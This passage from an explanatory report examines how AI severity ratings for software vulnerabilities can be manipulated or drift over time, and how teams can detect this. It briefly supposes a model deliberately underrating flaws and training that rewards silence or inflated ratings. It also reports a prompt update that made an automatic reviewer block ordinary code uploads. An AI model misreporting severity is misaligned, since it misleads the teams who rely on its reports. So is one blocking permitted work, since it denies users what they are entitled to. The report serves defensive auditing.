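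The risk that models will learn to underrate vulnerabilities is also conjecture, but some products already collect feedback that could encourage it. OpenAI's Codex Security can learn from users' corrections, and users will rarely correct a rating for being too low. If most corrections lower a rating, the agent could learn to lower all its ratings.

A model could in principle also underrate a flaw deliberately, though none of the published comparisons of severity ratings shows this.

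### Which checks resist which manipulation

| Manipulation | Check that resists it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A finder exaggerates a report | Reproduce the flaw and rate only the demonstrated effects | Worse attacks that nobody has tried |
| A vendor scores its product too low | Get a second score, with reasons for each metric | Conditions that only the vendor knows |
| Someone adds reassuring text | Review the code without the text, then check each claim separately | Claims about firewalls or other systems outside the code |
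| Someone fakes EPSS signals | Look for working exploit code or confirmed attacks behind a sudden rise | Real attacks that no sensor has recorded |
| Training rewards inflated ratings | Have people rate findings without seeing the model's rating | Errors that the reviewers share with the model |
| Training rewards silence | Audit a random sample of low-rated findings and search the same code independently | Flaws that neither search finds |

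Trying to reproduce the flaw would have quickly exposed the fake debugger output sent to curl, but reproduction doesn't reveal a vendor's false claim that customers never use the affected feature. A second model offers little protection if it reads the same misleading comment as the first. A team that lets a model close findings without human review should check the reasons for low ratings first, because finders, maintainers and reviewers already have cause to challenge high ones.

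## How ratings drift over time

The meaning of a severity rating can change over time even if nobody tampers with it. A team might choose a cutoff because reviewers confirmed 80% of its model's "high" ratings, then find a year later that reviewers confirm only half. The model, the scale, the mix of bugs, the attackers or the reviewers may have changed in the meantime.

### A new model or prompt

A security product's ratings can change whenever its developer updates the underlying model. *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that OpenAI reduced over-reported severity and, in one case, cut noise by 84% over repeated scans of the same repositories. A customer who counted "high" findings each month would probably have seen the number fall, and could have mistaken a change in the scanner for an improvement in the code.

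Changing suppliers has a similar effect. Of the 11,353 findings that Codex Security rated high or critical in the 30 days before its launch, 792 (7%) were critical. In Anthropic's November table, the share for Claude was 302 of 1,430 (21%). The two scanned different code, and Anthropic's table covers only selected findings, so the gap doesn't show that Claude uses the label more freely. But a team that calls engineers in for every critical finding could see its workload change when it switches.

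A new prompt can shift a model's judgments even if the model stays the same. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can use an automatic reviewer to decide whether to allow actions that its standing permissions don't cover. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer is meant to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an update to the reviewer's prompt made it treat ordinary uploads of code to a developer's own private repository as data theft. The update came with version 0.144.0, released on 9 July (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0*, 2026).

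OpenAI restored the old policy in version 0.144.2 on 13 July. In its release note, which Vaughan quotes, OpenAI describes "rolling back a prompting regression". This confirms the faulty prompt and the reversal, but the account of which actions the reviewer flagged comes from Vaughan, who doesn't say how many users were affected.

This reviewer judged actions rather than vulnerabilities, but a severity rater that follows a written prompt could shift in the same way. The error would be harder to notice if the new prompt made the rater too lenient, because developers complain at once when a tool blocks their work, but not when a severe finding is rated below the cutoff.

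Sometimes no single update explains a change. In October 2025, after users reported that Codex was getting worse, Tibo (2025) wrote in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team had found no large fault behind a consistent decline. The team blamed several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction, which shortens a long session so the model can continue. A team that records only the model's name would miss such changes.

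### A new version of the scale

When a scoring scale changes, a fixed threshold selects different flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL disclosed in 2014, let strangers read a server's memory, including its encryption keys. The NVD scored it 5.0 under CVSS version 2 and 7.5 under version 3.1. A team that fixed only flaws scoring 7 or more would have fixed Heartbleed only under the newer version.

Moving from version 3.1 to version 4 can raise or lower a score, so no single adjustment to a cutoff would correct for both. The Temporal flaw that Claude found drops from 4.9 to 2.3 with roughly the same answers, so a cutoff at 4 would no longer catch it. The MinIO flaw rises from 4.9 to 6.9, so a cutoff at 5 would catch it only under version 4.

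Many lists also mix CVSS versions. When Empirical Security compared CVSS with EPSS, it took each CVE's score from the highest version published, because that is what users can get. On such a list, a cutoff of "7 or higher" sets different standards for different flaws, depending on who scored them and when.

EPSS thresholds also shift, in this case because the scores are estimated probabilities that depend on the attacks in the training data. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post comparing versions 3 and 4, explains that the developers added thousands of vulnerabilities used in ransomware and other malware. This unintentionally changed how much work a given threshold produced. The two versions produced the same workload at a threshold of about 2.5%, so a team using a cutoff well away from that point would have seen its workload change on the day of the switch.

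Version 5 brought another jump. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a history of one flaw's EPSS scores, records a change on 15 June 2026, the day FIRST began publishing version 5. The site's histories for *CVE-2026-5613*, *CVE-2025-5813* and *CVE-2026-9513* also show changes that day:

| Flaw | Score before | Score on 15 June | Effect on a team with a 0.5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5213 | 0.04% | 0.71% | Joins the list |
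| CVE-2026-5613 | 0.09% | 0.69% | Joins the list |
| CVE-2025-5813 | 0.52% | 0.23% | Leaves the list |
| CVE-2026-9513 | 4.84% | 1.06% | Stays on the list |

The site doesn't give a cause, but the most likely one is the new version. The first flaw's score had stayed between 0.04% and 0.05% since April, then rose about eighteenfold in a day. These four flaws are only examples and don't show how many others crossed a threshold.

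Version 5 ranks exploited flaws better than version 4, so most teams should want the new scores. They should also choose the threshold again, after checking how many flaws each value selects and how many exploited flaws it would have caught. Empirical Security offers paying customers "version stability", which would give them time to do this before they switch. Always fixing the same number of flaws would avoid sudden jumps in work, but the team would not do any more work when attacks really increased.

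### New findings and new attackers

A model's "high" ratings can become less reliable as severe flaws become rarer, even if the model itself doesn't change. Suppose a model rates 90% of severe flaws and 10% of minor ones as high. If 400 of 1,000 findings are severe, it marks 360 severe and 60 minor findings as high, so its "high" ratings are right 86% of the time. After the maintainers have fixed most of the severe flaws, a new batch of 1,000 findings might contain only 100 severe ones. The model would then mark 90 severe and 90 minor findings as high, so its "high" ratings would be right only half the time.

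The findings below the cutoff would become safer to skip, because the share of severe flaws among them would fall from 6.9% (40 of 580) to 1.2% (10 of 820). In a real project, the opposite could happen. If maintainers fix the easiest bugs to find first, the remaining bugs may include more logic flaws, which are harder to confirm and perhaps harder to rate.

The wider population of vulnerabilities is changing. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reports that organisations published 6,420 (46.3%) more CVEs through April than FIRST had predicted. The forecasters attributed this to changes in how people find and report flaws rather than to a broad decline in software quality. A model whose ratings were checked against CVEs from 2024 may therefore be rating a different mix of vulnerabilities now.

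The mix of findings in Anthropic's own figures has also changed. In May, Anthropic said on its dashboard that it reported the critical and high findings that humans had reviewed. By November, it said that it reported human-reviewed findings in general, "prioritizing" the critical and high ones. If the ledger now includes more medium findings, the share rated high will fall even if Claude rates severity as before.

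The share of findings confirmed as real is similarly hard to compare over time. It was 90.6% in May, 91.4% in the figure Garrity quoted in late summer, and 94.2% in November. The increase may reflect steady progress, but May's figure covers only findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, while November's covers every severity and several models.

Ratings can also become outdated as attackers grow more capable. A rater may call a flaw medium because exploiting it would take rare skill, but that reason weakens when a new model can do the work. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on 41 browser-engine flaws only four months after public models had failed on nearly all of them. Some of Claude's ratings date from November 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, so the rating of a finding still waiting from then may reflect a view of attackers that is a year out of date.

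### Reviewers who see the model's rating first

Teams check a model's ratings against those of human reviewers, but the model can influence the reviewers. Psychologists have shown that a first number can strongly anchor people's judgments even when it is meaningless. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case by rolling dice loaded to give a low or a high total. Those who rolled the high total chose an average sentence of 7.8 months, compared with 5.3 months for those who rolled the low one.

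Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's answer when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard cancer-risk categories, a task much like choosing a severity level. Each image came with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. In the main set of 40 images, 12 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

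| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The effect on security firms could be smaller, because they reproduce the bug and can find facts that contradict the model's report. But it could still be large for questions that reproducing the bug doesn't answer, such as how many users run the vulnerable configuration.

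If a model has a good record, its rating is evidence, and a sensible reviewer will move their own rating somewhat towards it. But the reviewer's rating then stops being an independent check on the model.

Growing trust can also make a model appear to improve. Suppose reviewers who can't see the model's ratings would agree with it 70% of the time. If reviewers who can see the ratings defer to the model in a third of the cases where they would otherwise disagree, agreement rises to 80%. If they later trust the model more and defer in 60% of those cases, agreement reaches 88%, although the model's ratings are no better. Conversely, some reviewers may start lowering Claude's ratings out of habit, now that Anthropic has said that firms tend to rate lower than Claude.

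### Corrections that narrow later scans

Feedback can change where a model looks for flaws as well as how it rates them. Codex Security uses its threat model of a project to search for flaws and rank them, and users' corrections to severity can change that threat model. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* advises users to edit the threat model when findings turn up in places they don't expect, and to list the areas they want reviewed first. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes the assumptions about criticality as adjustable by users.

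This is useful when the user is right. A team that never accepts files from strangers, for example, has good reason to rank file-handling bugs lower. But suppose the team lowers three file-upload findings because only employees can upload files, and the threat model then describes uploads as low risk. A year later, the company opens uploads to customers and nobody updates the threat model. If the scanner now checks the upload code less thoroughly, it will report fewer bugs there, and the team may take the drop in reports as proof that the code is safe.

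OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of whether this happens. But the threat model is readable text, so a team can keep dated copies and review them whenever the product changes. The team can also occasionally scan with a newly generated threat model and compare the findings. A severe flaw that appears only in the new scan would suggest that earlier corrections had narrowed the search too far.

### How steady agreement can hide a weaker label

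Anthropic reported 89% exact agreement between Claude and its reviewers in April and 88% in November. Such steady figures are compatible with a large change in what one label means. Here is an invented example in which reviewers check 1,000 findings in spring and another 1,000 in autumn, after the developer has updated the model:

| Model's rating | Spring: findings | Spring: reviewers agreed | Autumn: findings | Autumn: reviewers agreed |
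|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 100 | 85 (85%) | 160 | 80 (50%) |
| High | 600 | 530 (88%) | 600 | 570 (95%) |
| Medium or low | 300 | 265 (88%) | 240 | 230 (96%) |
| All | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 1,000 | 880 (88%) |

The new version is more accurate at the lower levels, which exactly offsets its mistakes at the critical level. A team that calls in engineers for every critical finding would have had 15 false alarms in spring and 80 in autumn. Counting ratings within one level as agreement wouldn't reveal the problem either, because most of the wrong "critical" ratings should probably be "high", one level down.

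In both the real November table and the autumn columns, firms accepted far fewer of Claude's critical ratings than of its high ones. Without April's results by severity level, outsiders can't tell whether Claude's critical ratings have become less reliable or were always this unreliable.

### Detecting drift

The most direct way to test a new model or prompt is to have it rate a fixed set of old findings before anyone relies on it. Because the findings stay the same, any change in the ratings must come from the rater. The set should include logic flaws and plenty of findings rated medium or low, and the team should keep it private so that models can't learn the answers in training. For a reviewer like the one in Codex, the set would contain routine actions as well as dangerous ones. A set with a few ordinary code uploads would probably have caught the July error before release, though, as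 Vaughan points out, no such test can guarantee that a new prompt is better.

Some ratings will change by chance. Suppose an update changes 20 ratings in a set of 200, raising 15 and lowering five. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The team should therefore suspect that the new version gives higher ratings, and look at the 15 findings to see why. Stored reasons for each rating, or stored answers to each CVSS question, help because they may show that one answer accounts for most of the changes.

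A fixed set can't show whether the findings themselves have changed. It also misses errors that arise only when a model judges something it has just produced, as Khullar and colleagues found with code. The team therefore needs to track new findings as well, starting with the share that receives each label. In the example above, the team could have seen critical ratings rise from 10% to 16% of all findings before any reviewer opened one. If the new version also rates more of the fixed set critical, the update is the likely cause. If its ratings there haven't changed, the findings probably have.

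Second ratings of a random share of findings, made without seeing the model's rating, test how much that rating influences reviewers. If reviewers match the model 88% of the time when they can see its rating and 75% when they can't, about 13 percentage points of the agreement come from seeing it. New reviewers could also rate part of the fixed set blind each year, which would show whether human standards have moved or better attacks have made old flaws more serious.

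None of these checks shows how many severe flaws are currently rated below the cutoff, so the team also has to repeat its random audit of findings below the cutoff and record the miss rate each time. An audit done before a model update is weak evidence of how accurate the ratings are afterward.

Outsiders can only partly check whether Claude's severity ratings drift over time. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding's record, including its severity ratings, so nobody can quietly rewrite a rating afterwards. If a firm later revises its rating, Anthropic shows the new one beside the original. But the record has no field for which Claude model made the rating, so outsiders can't compare one model with the next. Sorting findings by date is an imperfect substitute, because after August the date on the public cards changed from when a finding was "reported to tracker" to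 when it was "discovered or logged", which can be earlier. Adding the model and prompt version to each record would let anyone check whether a change in the ratings began with an update to either.
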